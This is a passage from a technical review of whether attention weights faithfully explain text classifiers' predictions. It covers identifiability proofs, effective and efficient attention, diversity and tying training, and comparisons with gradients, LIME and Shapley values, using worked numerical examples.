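Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail a yes-or-no test of faithfulness. An explanation simplifies what the model did, so it loses information, and someone who looks hard enough will find inputs where the missing information matters. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or group of inputs. The inputs mattered for the diabetes notes, for example, where attention was hard to replace only on the positive notes.

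They offer no formula for this and call for others to develop one. Amini and Kosseim's later score is graded, but it rates a model on a whole data set, so a reader can't use it to decide whether to trust a particular heatmap. How much faithfulness is enough also depends on what the explanation is for, so it can't be determined from a score alone.

Bastings and Filippova complain that papers on attention rarely say who needs the explanation or what for. They find that the implied user is usually a model developer who wants to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and they see no good reason to use attention for this. They recommend saliency methods, which estimate each input word's effect on the output. These methods usually follow the whole computation from the input words to the prediction, while an attention weight describes only one step. Convenience is a poor reason to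 prefer attention, because computing the gradient that many saliency methods use takes about one line of code and one backward pass.

Their distinction between sensitivity and saliency explains why the choice of gradient method matters. A plain gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the prediction responds to small changes in the input. Saliency is how much the input's current value contributes to the prediction, and one way to estimate it is to multiply the gradient by the input vector.

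The invented review "a dull film" shows the difference. Here the gradient is that of the total before the output layer turns it into a probability, with the hidden states as inputs and the attention weights held fixed. The length of the gradient at each word is then that word's attention weight times a constant, so "a" still gets 14% of the importance. Multiplying the gradient by the hidden state gives each word's exact contribution to the total of −4.00, which is 0 for "a", −3.77 for "dull" and −0.23 for "film".

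Bibal and colleagues reply that models already learn attention to improve performance, so it would be useful if the weights could also serve as an explanation without an extra tool. This reply is weak if the extra tool is one line of code. A better reply is that saliency methods also have faults, as Bastings and Filippova admit. Deleting a word can produce a text unlike anything in training, so the output may change for that reason alone, and some saliency methods have given unreliable results. A list of scores for single words is also an explanation only in a very narrow sense. Bastings and Filippova accept that attention may suit other users and goals, and that what attention heads do is worth studying for its own sake.

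### Can attention be a cause?

Grimsley and colleagues object to the kind of explanation researchers have sought. They argue that the experiments by Jain and Wallace and by Serrano and Smith were attempts to find causal explanations, and they assess these attempts using the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation. On this account, an explanation must show what would have happened if things had been different. The evidence has to come from "surgical" interventions, which change one factor while holding the other relevant factors constant. For example, if A affects both B and C, and B also affects C, one must hold B fixed to measure A's own effect on C.

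Grimsley and colleagues argue that changing attention weights isn't a surgical intervention, because the weights are the product of earlier layers that also affect the output. They conclude that attention weights alone cannot causally explain a model's behavior. If the interventions aren't valid, neither side of the dispute can use them to show whether attention causes a prediction. Grimsley and colleagues add that a strange heatmap isn't necessarily wrong, since the model may have learned a real pattern that people don't expect.

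The claim that nobody can change one part of a model in isolation seems too strong. Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights while keeping every hidden state and the output layer the same, a degree of control that few laboratory experiments allow. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes a method of causal explanation that depends on this control, in which researchers systematically vary a model's components and study the effects on its behavior. The central operation, an interchange intervention, gives a component the value it would have had on another input. The trained model itself produces that value, which partly addresses the complaint that no model produced Jain and Wallace's weights.

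Still, Grimsley and colleagues have identified an ambiguity. "What if the model had attended to another word?" could mean that the hidden states stay the same, as in Jain and Wallace's search, or that the whole model is different, as with the trained adversary. The two versions can have different answers, and we can't learn from either what would have happened if the *word* had been different. Deleting or replacing a word addresses that more directly, because no earlier layer of the model determines the input.

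Grimsley and colleagues recommend non-causal explanations instead. One of their examples is the mathematical explanation that nobody could cross all the bridges of Königsberg exactly once because the layout of the bridges made such a route impossible. They criticize explanations that look causal but only produce a feeling of understanding, which they call "causal fake news".

### What people get from heatmaps

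Whether attention heatmaps match human judgment is a separate question from whether they help anyone. Sen and colleagues (2020) studied the first question using Worcester Polytechnic Institute's *YELP-HAT Dataset*. They asked people to highlight the important words in a classification task and compared the highlighted words with attention maps. Bibal and colleagues report that the annotators agreed with each other about 70% of the time, and that attention over a bidirectional recurrent network matched their choices fairly well, especially on words whose importance they agreed on. Bibal and colleagues also describe a less favorable result from Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), who found that a significant share of attention went to punctuation on several data sets.

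*Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) reports a similar result from comparing the words that sentiment classifiers attend to with those that readers look at. With a window of four words, the overlap was about 50% on one data set and 40% on another, which is higher than for random attention but far from complete.

Models whose attention is closer to people's aren't always better. In *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020), 23 people read film plots and answered questions while a device tracked their eyes. Recurrent and convolutional networks performed better when their attention was more like the readers'. XLNet, a transformer, performed best, but its performance was unrelated to how similar its attention was to theirs. For images, *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural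 Networks* (2019) found that learned attention is not necessarily close to human attention, although closer attention went with better performance at telling similar categories apart. If an accurate model uses a text differently from people, a faithful explanation may well look odd to them.

The evidence on whether attention heatmaps help users is mixed. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), medical experts classified research articles by study design, for instance as systematic reviews or randomized trials. XLNet classified the articles accurately, but the experts didn't find its attention weights particularly helpful for explaining the predictions. Their ratings depended partly on how the researchers displayed the weights.

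Bastings and Filippova cite an experiment by Strout and colleagues (2019) in which people completed a task faster with heatmaps of supervised attention, which is trained to match what people consider important, than with heatmaps of random or ordinary attention. Bibal and colleagues consider supervised attention promising because several studies found that it also improves accuracy. But because the weights are trained to resemble human judgment, they are more plausible by design. That resemblance is therefore not evidence about the model, and the weights' faithfulness still has to be tested separately.

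### Trust that the explanation hasn't earned

People can trust a plausible explanation even when it is unfaithful. This view suggests giving developers faithful explanations and everyone else whatever they find useful, which risks creating that misplaced trust. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained models whose attention maps misled human reviewers. Experts may also be vulnerable. Jacovi and Goldberg cite a study by Kaur and colleagues (2019) in which even experts trusted explanations too much.

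Grimsley and colleagues warn that a misleading explanation could lead people who want to overturn a decision to work on changing factors that had no effect on it, developers to spend money fixing the wrong thing, and regulators to enforce anti-discrimination law based on a false understanding of the model. The judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example makes a similar mistake, taking a convincing heatmap for the model's actual reasoning about a defendant.

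The best reply is that an unfaithful heatmap mainly harms people who use it to learn how the model works. A hospital coder can use a highlighted phrase to find the right place in a long record, then read the record and judge for herself whether the phrase supports the diagnosis code. Whether the phrase produced the prediction matters less to her. For other uses, people could apply Jacovi and Goldberg's graded standard and rely on a method only for the tasks or inputs where it has proved sufficiently faithful.

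## Whether many attention patterns for one output defeat the explanation

Jain and Wallace found very different attention weights that gave the same prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter correctly replied that such alternatives are bound to exist. But texts differ in how much the weights can change before the prediction does, and the reasons for these differences matter more than the existence of alternatives.

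### How far the weights can move

In a classifier with one attention layer, each word has a score sₜ = θ · hₜ, where θ is the output vector. The prediction depends on the attention weights αₜ only through one number, the weighted sum S = Σₜ αₜsₜ.

If three words have scores of 1, 3 and 2, weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both give a total of 2. No word gets weight in both heatmaps, so their JSD is 0.693, the maximum, while the TVD between the predictions is 0.

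The weights of a 179-word review can move in 177 directions, but how far they can go before some weight would have to be negative depends on the scores. Suppose one word has score M and all the others have scores of at most m. To reach a total S, the weight w on that word must satisfy wM + (1 − w)m ≥ S, so

w ≥ (S − m) / (M − m)

In the invented review "a dull film", the scores are 0, −6 and −1, and the total is −4. With the signs reversed, M is 6, m is 1 and S is 4, so "dull" must keep at least 60% of the attention in any heatmap that gives exactly the same prediction. This may be why attention was hard to replace on the positive diabetes notes. If a few telltale words score far above all the others, the attention has to stay on them. In an ordinary film review, many words score above the total and many below it, so the attention can go almost anywhere.

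Very different heatmaps are also easier to find when the model is confident, whatever the quality of its attention, because a search for alternatives has to allow small changes in the prediction. If the probability may change by 0.01, the total can change by only 0.04 when the prediction is 0.5. When the prediction is 0.998, the total is 6.2, and any total above about 4.4 stays within the limit.

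### More tokens than a transformer head can keep apart

An attention head in a transformer outputs a vector, so keeping its output fixed imposes many equations on the weights instead of one. Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) that different weights can still produce the same output once the text is long enough. They call attention weights identifiable if only one set of weights could have produced the head's output.

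For one position in the text, the head's output is aT. Here a is the row of attention weights, and T is a matrix with one row per token, containing the vector that the token would contribute at full weight. The head computes these vectors from value vectors of length d, which is 64 in the standard version of BERT. The rank of T, meaning the number of linearly independent rows, is therefore at most d. If the text has n tokens and n is larger than d, some rows are combinations of others, and there are nonzero vectors x for which xT = 0. Adding such an x to the weights leaves the output unchanged:

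(a + x)T = aT + xT = aT

The vectors x form the left null space of T, which has at least n − d dimensions. For the new weights to sum to 1, the entries of x must sum to 0, which removes at most one dimension. The new weights also can't be negative, but softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough step in any remaining direction keeps them positive. For a text of 128 tokens, BERT has at least 63 such directions, and for 512 tokens at least 447.

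Everything after the head receives the same vector, so the model's final output cannot change either. However, the proof guarantees only that the weights differ, and they may differ only slightly. When one token has nearly all the attention, the other weights are close to zero and can hardly fall further. Brunner and colleagues note that this leaves very little room to change the weights in some directions.

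"On Identifiability in Transformers" proposes *effective attention*, which is what remains of the weights after removing the part that has no effect on the output. If a is the vector of weights and T is the matrix whose rows are the tokens' contributions, effective attention is a minus its projection onto the left null space of T. Suppose three tokens have contributions of 1, 0 and −1, and weights of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). The output is 0.97. The effective attention is (0.485, 0, −0.485), which also gives 0.97.

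These numbers sum to 0, and one is negative. Effective attention is therefore not a probability distribution in general, and JSD cannot compare two sets of effective attention weights, because its formula needs logarithms of non-negative weights. Brunner and colleagues used correlation instead. On Wikipedia passages, the correlation between ordinary and effective attention in BERT was 1 for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and fell as texts grew longer.

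They also found that effective attention lacks the large share on separator tokens in BERT's middle layers and the peak on punctuation in the last layers. This supports what Clark and colleagues had already suspected from gradients, that attention to separators does almost nothing. Effective attention could also help with attention sinks, since any token that contributes a zero vector gets an effective weight of zero.

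Effective attention always gives two tokens the same weight if they contribute the same vector, even when the model's original attention weights for them differ. For example, if a text mentions the garden twice and both mentions contribute the same vector, effective attention cannot show which one the model used.

### An attempt to restore uniqueness

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, want weights that are unique and can still serve as a heatmap. Their *efficient attention* subtracts less than effective attention does, removing only the part of the weights that changes neither the head's output nor the sum of the weights. The remaining weights therefore always sum to 1. Brunner and colleagues had considered this version but set it aside because they were unsure how to interpret it.

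The uniqueness claim is correct for a given matrix T, because two sets of weights with the same output aT always have the same efficient attention. Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient weights are never negative, which would make them a probability distribution, but the three tokens above show that this is false. Computing efficient attention amounts to fitting a straight line to the weights by least squares, with the tokens' contributions as the horizontal coordinate. For contributions of 1, 0 and −1 and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the line has a slope of 0.485 and an intercept of 0.333. The efficient weights are the fitted values, (0.818, 0.333, −0.152).

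The example satisfies every condition in the paper. The original weights are positive and sum to 1, the text has more than d + 1 tokens, and the part that the projection removes, (0.162, −0.323, 0.162), sums to 0 and is at right angles to the rest. The error is in the last step of a proof by induction. The claim holds for two tokens. To get from n tokens to n + 1, Naim and Asher express the last weight through the others and then apply the result for n tokens. But that result requires the n weights to sum to 1, and the first n weights no longer do. In the example, the first two efficient weights sum to 1.15.

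One could instead choose, from all the sets of non-negative weights that sum to 1 and give the same output, the one closest to uniform. This set is always unique, and in this example it is (0.97, 0.03, 0). JSD could compare such sets, but they would also include a part of the attention that does not affect the output. Brunner and colleagues also mention this option and leave it to later research.

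Naim and Asher's experiments use Wiegreffe and Pinter's models, each with a single attention layer. The first two columns of the table give root-mean-square differences between predictions. The last column gives the distance between the base model's efficient weights and the trained adversary's. A distance of 0 means the weights are identical, and any two heatmaps with no words in common are at least 0.71 apart.

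| Data set | Predictions: ordinary and efficient weights | Predictions: base model and adversary | Efficient weights: base model and adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| AG News | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| SST | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The first experiment replaced ordinary weights with efficient ones, which in theory should not change the predictions. The predictions differed by 0.02 to 0.03, which Naim and Asher attribute to approximation, though that seems large for rounding error.

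In the second experiment, Naim and Asher expected the base model and the adversary to have the same efficient weights, and they call the differences negligible. The last column does not support this. On 20 Newsgroups, the weights are about as far apart as heatmaps with no words in common. Naim and Asher blame the small size of that data set, which also made the adversary a poor copy of the base model. But on IMDb, where the two models' predictions are close, the distance is still 0.33. There was little reason to expect a match, because the adversary has its own hidden states and the uniqueness result holds only for weights on the same hidden states.

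In their third experiment, Naim and Asher tried to show that different efficient weights produce different predictions. They replaced every attention weight α with 1 − α, and the predictions did change. But the new weights for a text of n words sum to n − 1 instead of 1, which makes the averaged vector far larger than any in training. The average weight rises from 1/n to 1 − 1/n, an increase of 0.89 for a sentence of 19 words and 0.99 for a review of 179. The reported distances between the two sets of efficient weights, from 0.88 to 0.98, probably reflect little more than this increase. The experiment therefore doesn't show that moving attention from some words to others changes the prediction.

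Even a correct version of efficient attention would not answer Jain and Wallace, because they kept the *prediction* fixed, while the uniqueness result is about the averaged vector. In "a dull film", the three hidden states are linearly independent, so only one set of weights gives the averaged vector, and efficient attention equals ordinary attention. But other sets of weights, all on one line, give the same prediction, and efficient attention does not rule them out. The same should be true of most sentences in SST, because they have about 19 words and the models' hidden states have at least 128 entries.

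### Weights the model could have produced

The alternative weights discussed so far would give the same output if someone inserted them, but the model's own scoring function may not be able to compute them. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) argue in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that Brunner and colleagues overlooked this restriction.

A head computes its scores by multiplying queries by keys, which are vectors it derives from each token. If these vectors have 64 entries, the matrix of scores has a rank of at most 64, however long the text is. The head can produce an alternative attention matrix only if applying the softmax to some score matrix within that limit gives that result. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on IMDb and took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they built 1,000 alternative matrices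 using Brunner and colleagues' method. All of them would have required a score matrix of full rank, so the head could not have produced any.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Bhardwaj and colleagues built the alternatives from random coefficients, and random matrices almost always have full rank. Random sampling would therefore miss the alternatives that the head could produce, even if there were infinitely many. They accordingly conclude that attention is more identifiable than previously thought, not that it is unique.

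A rough count of equations shows why the size of the keys matters. If the keys stay fixed, a query of 64 numbers has 64 unknowns for one position, and matching the head's output gives 64 equations. Such a system usually has separate solutions rather than a continuous range. Shorter queries and keys make any alternative less likely to exist. This is not a proof, and the keys could change too.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested shorter keys on ten classification data sets, and accuracy held steady or improved. On IMDb it was 88.4% with keys of a single number and 80.3% with the usual 64. They also tried value vectors of 512 entries, which removed the null space for reviews of up to about 380 tokens and did not reduce accuracy either. However, the success of one-number keys suggests that the tasks depend little on attention, a criticism Wiegreffe and Pinter made of several of the classification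 tasks.

The BiLSTM classifiers have a similar restriction because they use the same query vector for every text. With dot-product attention, if a text has fewer tokens than the hidden states have dimensions, some query vector can produce almost any weights for that text. But a vector that moves attention from "waste" to "was" in one review will usually have an unhelpful effect on the next. Only the trained adversary is restricted to a single query vector for all texts.

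Ordinary training can also produce different attention patterns, without any adversary. A Dyck language consists of correctly nested brackets of several types, such as "([])". Transformers can learn to generate these strings with very different attention patterns, although one might expect them to attend to the latest unclosed bracket, since it determines which closing bracket is allowed. After "([", for example, only "]" is allowed. The task is artificial, but we know which bracket determines the answer, whereas we don't have an equivalent for film reviews. Someone who looks at only one head may see a recognizable algorithm in one model and none in another that works equally well.

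Any alternative attention weights can be used to test whether this model's output layer depends on where attention is placed. But to support the claim that an equally good model would have attended to different tokens, the weights must be ones that a model could produce.

### When every hidden state gives the same answer

Randomly shuffling the weights often left the prediction intact, and the existence of alternative attention patterns doesn't explain why. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) attributes this result to hidden states that are too similar. If all the hidden states point in nearly the same direction, so does every weighted average of them.

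They measure this with *conicity*, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all hidden states in the text. A value of 1 means all the vectors point the same way. In ordinary LSTM models, conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across twelve data sets. On the two sets of hospital notes it was 0.46 and 0.61, compared with 0.02 for vectors in random directions.

Conicity is only an indirect measure of whether the weights matter. The hidden states (10, 1) and (10, −1) each have a cosine of 0.995 with their mean. But an output vector of (0, 5) gives them scores of 5 and −5, so the final score depends heavily on which one gets the attention.

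Tutek and Šnajder compute the prediction a model would make if a single word had all the attention. They show a sentence for which nearly every word alone gives an ordinary model almost the same probability as the whole sentence does. On AG News, the average probability from a single word was 0.887. When the words give such similar predictions, shuffling the attention weights can hardly change the output.

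They suspect this happens because training does not reward a hidden state for preserving information about its own word. The encoder can copy the prediction to every position without making the classifier less accurate. This would explain Jain and Wallace's observation about "waste" and "was", because the hidden state at "was" would already contain the prediction.

### Training models to have more informative weights

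If similar hidden states are the problem, one can train the encoder to keep them apart, which Mohankumar and colleagues tried in two ways. Their Orthogonal LSTM subtracts from each hidden state its component along the mean of the earlier ones. Their Diversity LSTM is an ordinary LSTM trained with a penalty on conicity.

On IMDb, the diversity penalty lowered conicity from 0.69 to 0.08 and accuracy from 89.5% to 88.5%. Mohankumar and colleagues report that shuffling the attention weights affects the new models' predictions, and that their attention agrees better with gradients and puts little weight on punctuation. Ordinary models gave punctuation 28.6% of the attention on Yelp and 34.0% on Amazon, though it makes up about 11% of the tokens in each. People also preferred the Diversity LSTM's heatmaps in 62% to 99% of cases across tasks, which is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.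 *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, a 2022 survey, adds that the extracts supporting the predictions became shorter and the attention on them more concentrated.

Forcing the hidden states apart could prevent the encoder from using context. A network that processes each word separately scored 88.3% on IMDb and 80.1% on SST, about the same as the Diversity LSTM (88.5% and 80.0%). On these data sets, making the weights more informative may have removed everything the recurrent encoder had added. But on Amazon reviews, the Diversity LSTM scored 92.9% and the word-by-word network 87.9%, so the Diversity LSTM kept most of the benefit of context.

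Tutek and Šnajder instead keep each hidden state close to its own word. One method, *tying*, penalizes the squared distance between a hidden state and its word's vector. Another also trains the encoder to guess randomly masked words from their context. The simplest appends the word's vector to the hidden state. The table gives F1 scores in percent for models with additive attention, and the brackets show how much the score drops when the trained attention weights are shuffled.

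| Data set | Ordinary model | Word vector appended | Tying | Guessing hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 (−5.0) | 83.7 (−4.7) | 83.5 (−18.0) | 82.8 (−15.6) |
| AG News | 95.9 (−3.9) | 95.9 (−2.6) | 95.0 (−14.6) | 95.2 (−6.6) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 (−14.1) | 91.3 (−28.2) | 91.4 (−43.2) | 91.5 (−66.0) |
| IMDb | 88.3 (−13.4) | 88.3 (−14.0) | 87.1 (−43.3) | 87.5 (−26.5) |
| Anemia | 92.4 (−22.4) | 92.8 (−22.2) | 91.3 (−27.6) | 89.7 (−37.7) |

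Both tying and guessing hidden words made the models depend much more on their attention weights, and usually lowered F1 by about one point. With tying, neutral words on their own gave probabilities near one half, as they should, and the average for AG News fell from 0.887 to 0.615. Appending the word's vector had little effect except on 20 Newsgroups. Making information about the word available is evidently not enough, because the output layer can keep using the part of the hidden state that contains the verdict.

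A larger loss from shuffling shows that the weights matter, but they may still highlight the wrong words. Tutek and Šnajder acknowledge that their methods are not foolproof. They tried encoders with more layers, in experiments they call far from conclusive. In an ordinary model for IMDb, the loss from shuffling fell from 13.4 points with one layer to 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. If this pattern is general, the weights matter less in deeper encoders.

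Sparse attention, a different remedy, replaces the softmax with a function such as sparsemax, which can give most words a weight of exactly zero. For "a dull film", with scores of 0.5, 2 and 1 before the softmax, sparsemax puts all the attention on "dull". Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, found no evidence that sparse attention explains predictions better, even though heatmaps with fewer highlighted words look like better explanations. They tested BiLSTMs and transformers on IMDb, SST and 20 Newsgroups. As they made attention sparser, its correlation with the importance of the input words went down.

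The hidden states again seem to be the reason. Meister and colleagues measured how evenly the input words influence each hidden state, on a scale from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). For BiLSTMs on IMDb, the value was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax, so each hidden state still mixed many words. If a heatmap highlights only three positions, the hidden states at those positions may therefore summarize the whole review. Meister and colleagues suspect that sparse attention even leads the encoder to spread information across positions.

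One of their supporting results is hard to interpret. They write that the importance of the input words becomes more evenly spread as attention becomes sparser, but the correlations they report are negative, which means the opposite by their own definition of the sparsity setting. The lower agreement between attention and importance doesn't depend on this result. They also cite a contrary finding by Treviso and Martins (2020) that sparse attention made a different kind of explanation more useful.

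### Incomplete, or no explanation at all

Suppose a student scores 60, 80 and 70 on three exams. If the first two count for half each and the third doesn't count, the final mark is 70. It would also be 70 if only the third exam counted. The official weights still help explain the final mark, because together with the three scores they fully account for it. But if the student had scored 70 on every exam, the weights would not help explain the final mark, because any other weights would have given the same result.

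Naim and Asher apply a stricter standard, taken from the philosopher David Lewis. A factor explains a prediction if it was present and the prediction would have been different without it. An exact set of attention weights fails this test whenever other weights give the same prediction. The official exam weights fail for the same reason, which suggests that the standard is too strict when applied to an exact set of weights.

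Philosophers call a related problem overdetermination. If two stones hit a window at the same moment and either would have broken it, neither passes Lewis's test, yet it would be strange to say that nothing broke the window. Naim and Asher accept that overdetermination can be harmless in text classification, since a film review may contain several passages that are each enough to make it favorable. They object to large and varied sets of sufficient weights, because people will want to know what those weights have in common. In a single-layer classifier, the weights all give the same total score, but a heatmap doesn't show the scores, so readers can't see what the weights have in common.

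In Jain and Wallace's question about Sandra, the answer is genuinely overdetermined, so a heatmap that highlights only one mention of the garden is incomplete but not wrong. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply that there can be more than one explanation works well here, but less well for the film review if "was" can replace "waste" only because the encoder has copied the verdict to every position. In that case, as with the student with three identical marks, the alternatives do defeat the explanation, because the heatmap suggests that attending to "waste" made the difference when attending to almost any word would have led to the same prediction.

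A JSD of 0.69 and a TVD of 0 are possible both when the text contains several sufficient reasons for the prediction and when the position of the attention explains little, so we can't use these measures to tell the two cases apart. The score of each hidden state can help. If neutral words score near zero and several loaded words score high, the text probably contains several sufficient reasons. If the neutral words score as high as the loaded ones, the position of the attention explains little.

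Readers of a heatmap usually see no scores, so they can't tell which kind of text they are looking at. Tutek and Šnajder cite two views on what this means for trust. Cynthia Rudin (2019) holds that if even a small fraction of a model's explanations are wrong, one can't trust the others. Zachary Lipton (2016) would still trust a model that makes mistakes if people would make mistakes on the same cases. Attention heatmaps have trouble meeting even this more lenient standard, because a person who read "what a waste of time" would not base the verdict on the word "was".

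## What attention weights should be tested against

Jain and Wallace's first argument against using attention weights as explanations is that they agree poorly with gradients and leave-one-out scores. This counts against attention only if those scores are a good guide to which words the model used, and for most trained networks nobody has a correct ranking of the words to check them against. Jain and Wallace say they do not treat the scores as ground truth, but that poor agreement with several of them "ought to give pause to practitioners".

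### Importance methods disagree too

Their best support for using gradient and leave-one-out scores is that the two agree with each other better than either does with attention. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) checked whether this holds for five newer methods. LIME repeatedly removes random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the actual text. DeepLIFT compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a blank input. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are variants of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT that approximate Shapley values, a way of dividing credit from game theory.

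Neely and colleagues applied these methods to Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM and to DistilBERT, a small transformer, using 500 texts from each of five data sets, two of film reviews and three of sentence pairs. In the BiLSTM, the average Kendall's τ was 0.43 between two importance methods and 0.18 between an importance method and attention, so Jain and Wallace's pattern held. In DistilBERT, the averages were 0.11 between two importance methods and 0.17 between an importance method and attention. By this standard, attention does better than the importance methods in a transformer, or at least agrees with them more than they agree with each other. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, for example, had a τ of 0.87 on SST in the BiLSTM but only 0.05 in DistilBERT.

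Two rankings that are both close to an ideal ranking must also be fairly close to each other. If the τ between two methods is 0.11, at least one of them has a τ of at most about 0.55 with any ideal ranking. Anyone who judges methods by agreement must therefore conclude that at most one of the five comes near the ideal in DistilBERT. Neely and colleagues reject agreement as a test, arguing that several rankings may be equally faithful because a ranking captures only a small part of what a model does. For instance, when two words together make one sentence contradict another, it is unclear which word should rank higher.

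The reversal in DistilBERT also involves a change in how attention was measured. Neely and colleagues used raw attention weights for the BiLSTM but attention rollout for DistilBERT. Rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much of each input token's information reaches the last layer. Other ways of combining heads and layers can give very different rankings. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that rollout was almost uncorrelated with the mean or the maximum of the attention weights (r² of at most 0.054) in the language models it compared.

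Two methods can also agree because they work in similar ways. For this reason, Neely and colleagues left comparisons between a method and its own SHAP variant out of the averages. The same caution applies, less strongly, to gradients and leave-one-out. Both measure how the output responds to a change in a word, so they should tend to agree in a model that responds smoothly, even if neither identifies what the model relied on.

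### What Kendall's τ counts

Suppose one method ranks the words of a ten-word text from 1 to 10, and another gives the same words the ranks 1, 2, 3, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. The methods agree completely about the three most important words. Ten words form 45 pairs. The rankings agree on the 3 pairs within the top three and on the 21 pairs that match a top word with a lower one, and disagree on the 21 pairs among the other seven words. So

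τ = (24 − 21) / 45 = 0.07

A full reversal of the lower words is an extreme case, and in longer texts τ can be near zero without it. In a 179-word film review, two rankings that agree on the top three words and order the rest at random have an expected τ of 0.03.

τ can also be high when two methods disagree about the most important word, the one a reader would look at first. If the second method moves that word to last place among the ten and leaves the others in order, τ is 0.6, which is higher than any average that Jain and Wallace's preprint reports for the BiLSTM.

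Wen and colleagues used a weighted version of τ, in which errors among highly attended positions count more. They also found that when attention weights are nearly equal, their order does not reflect how informative the hidden states are. In a long text, most weights are small and close together, so an unweighted τ mostly measures the order of these weights, which carries little information.

Jain and Wallace reply that such noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. This is only partly convincing, because those two scores respond to similar changes and so could agree even on words that hardly matter. The low τ values from 2019 show that attention and gradients order the words of a text differently, but not that they disagree about the words that matter.

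### What attention, gradients and LIME compute

In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) used algebra instead of comparing rankings. For a transformer classifier with one attention layer and a linear output, they derived each method's explanation as a function of the model's parameters.

With a single head, let αₜ be the attention weight on token t, and let sₜ = θ · vₜ be the score that the output vector θ gives to the token's value vector. The model's output is then S = Σₜ αₜsₜ, as in the BiLSTM classifiers. With several heads, the output and the expressions below for the gradient and LIME are averages over heads. For token t, the three methods give:

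- attention: αₜ
- gradient: αₜ · [Wᵥᵀθ + ((sₜ − S)/√d) · Wₖᵀq]
- LIME, approximately: (3/2) · (αₜsₜ − αₜ′sₜ′)

Here Wᵥ and Wₖ are the matrices that produce value and key vectors, q is the query of the token used for classification, and d is the length of the keys. LIME replaces removed words with a placeholder token, and αₜ′ and sₜ′ are the placeholder's weight and score at the same position. The LIME formula assumes a long text with no repeated words, but Lopardo and colleagues found that it also matched LIME's actual output well on a 99-token review with some repeated words.

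Attention is the only one of the three that does not depend on θ. If a token has a score of zero, like "a" in the invented review "a dull film", its attention weight drops out of the LIME formula. If the placeholder's score is also zero, LIME ranks words by their exact contributions, which are attention times score.

The gradient has two parts because changing a token changes both what it contributes and how much attention it gets. Jain and Wallace held attention fixed, which leaves only αₜWᵥᵀθ. With one head, the size of this gradient ranks tokens exactly as attention does, as it did in "a dull film". High agreement between the two is therefore no evidence that attention is faithful, at least in a model this simple.

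The other part depends on αₜ(sₜ − S), which is how fast the output changes as a token's score before the softmax rises. For "a dull film" the values are 0.56 for "a", −1.26 for "dull" and 0.69 for "film". "Film" contributes −0.23 to the total, so it supports the negative verdict. But more attention to "film" would mean less to "dull", which would weaken the verdict. So whether "film" counts as evidence for or against the negative verdict depends on whether one measures its current contribution or the effect of giving it more attention. Methods that measure different things can therefore disagree without any of them being wrong.

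Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME provide more useful insights than attention weights alone. In their example review, "popular" gets the most attention, while the other methods all rank a different word first. Their algebra supports this conclusion for models with one attention layer. They did not derive formulas for deeper models, where approximation errors can build up from layer to layer. LIME also has a weakness. Its formula gives a word a score near zero whenever the word behaves like the placeholder, so the choice of placeholder affects the explanation.

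### Attention weights and Shapley values

Another way to choose a reference is to state what a fair score must satisfy and see which scores do. The economist Lloyd Shapley did this in 1953 for players who earn a payoff together. Here the players are words, and the payoff v(A) is some quality of the prediction, such as the model's confidence, when only the words in the set A are present. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, list three conditions:

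- Null player: a word that never changes the payoff gets zero.
- Symmetry: two words that always change the payoff equally get equal scores.
- Additivity: if one payoff is the sum of two others, so are the scores.

Together with the requirement that the scores add up to the whole payoff, these conditions leave only one solution, the Shapley value:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)]

The sum runs over all n! orders R in which the words could be added one by one, and B is the set of words that come before word i in R. A word's Shapley value is thus its average effect on the payoff when it is added. For a fixed payoff there is only one set of Shapley values, so the complaint that other heatmaps would do equally well does not apply to them. However, they take a lot of computation, because a 20-word sentence has about a million subsets of words.

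Shapley values also avoid a fault in leave-one-out. Suppose a model calls a review negative if it contains "awful" or "terrible", and the review contains both. Deleting either word alone doesn't change the prediction, so leave-one-out gives both zero. In the Shapley calculation, whichever word is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each averages ½ over the two orders.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky set out to prove that attention weights cannot be Shapley values for any payoff, unless all tokens receive equal attention. They assume the payoff must be the total outgoing attention. If a token attends to any tokens, its outgoing weights sum to 1, so it adds exactly 1 to the payoff of any set and must have a Shapley value of 1. This contradicts the unequal amounts of attention that tokens receive. A token that does not attend to any tokens, such as an input embedding, adds nothing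 and must have a value of 0, although it may receive attention.

The proof does not rule out every payoff. If the payoff of a set of words is the attention that those words *receive*, each word adds exactly its own attention weight to any set, so the weights are Shapley values. The requirement that scores add up to the whole payoff restricts only the payoff of the full set, but the proof assumes it also determines the payoffs of smaller sets.

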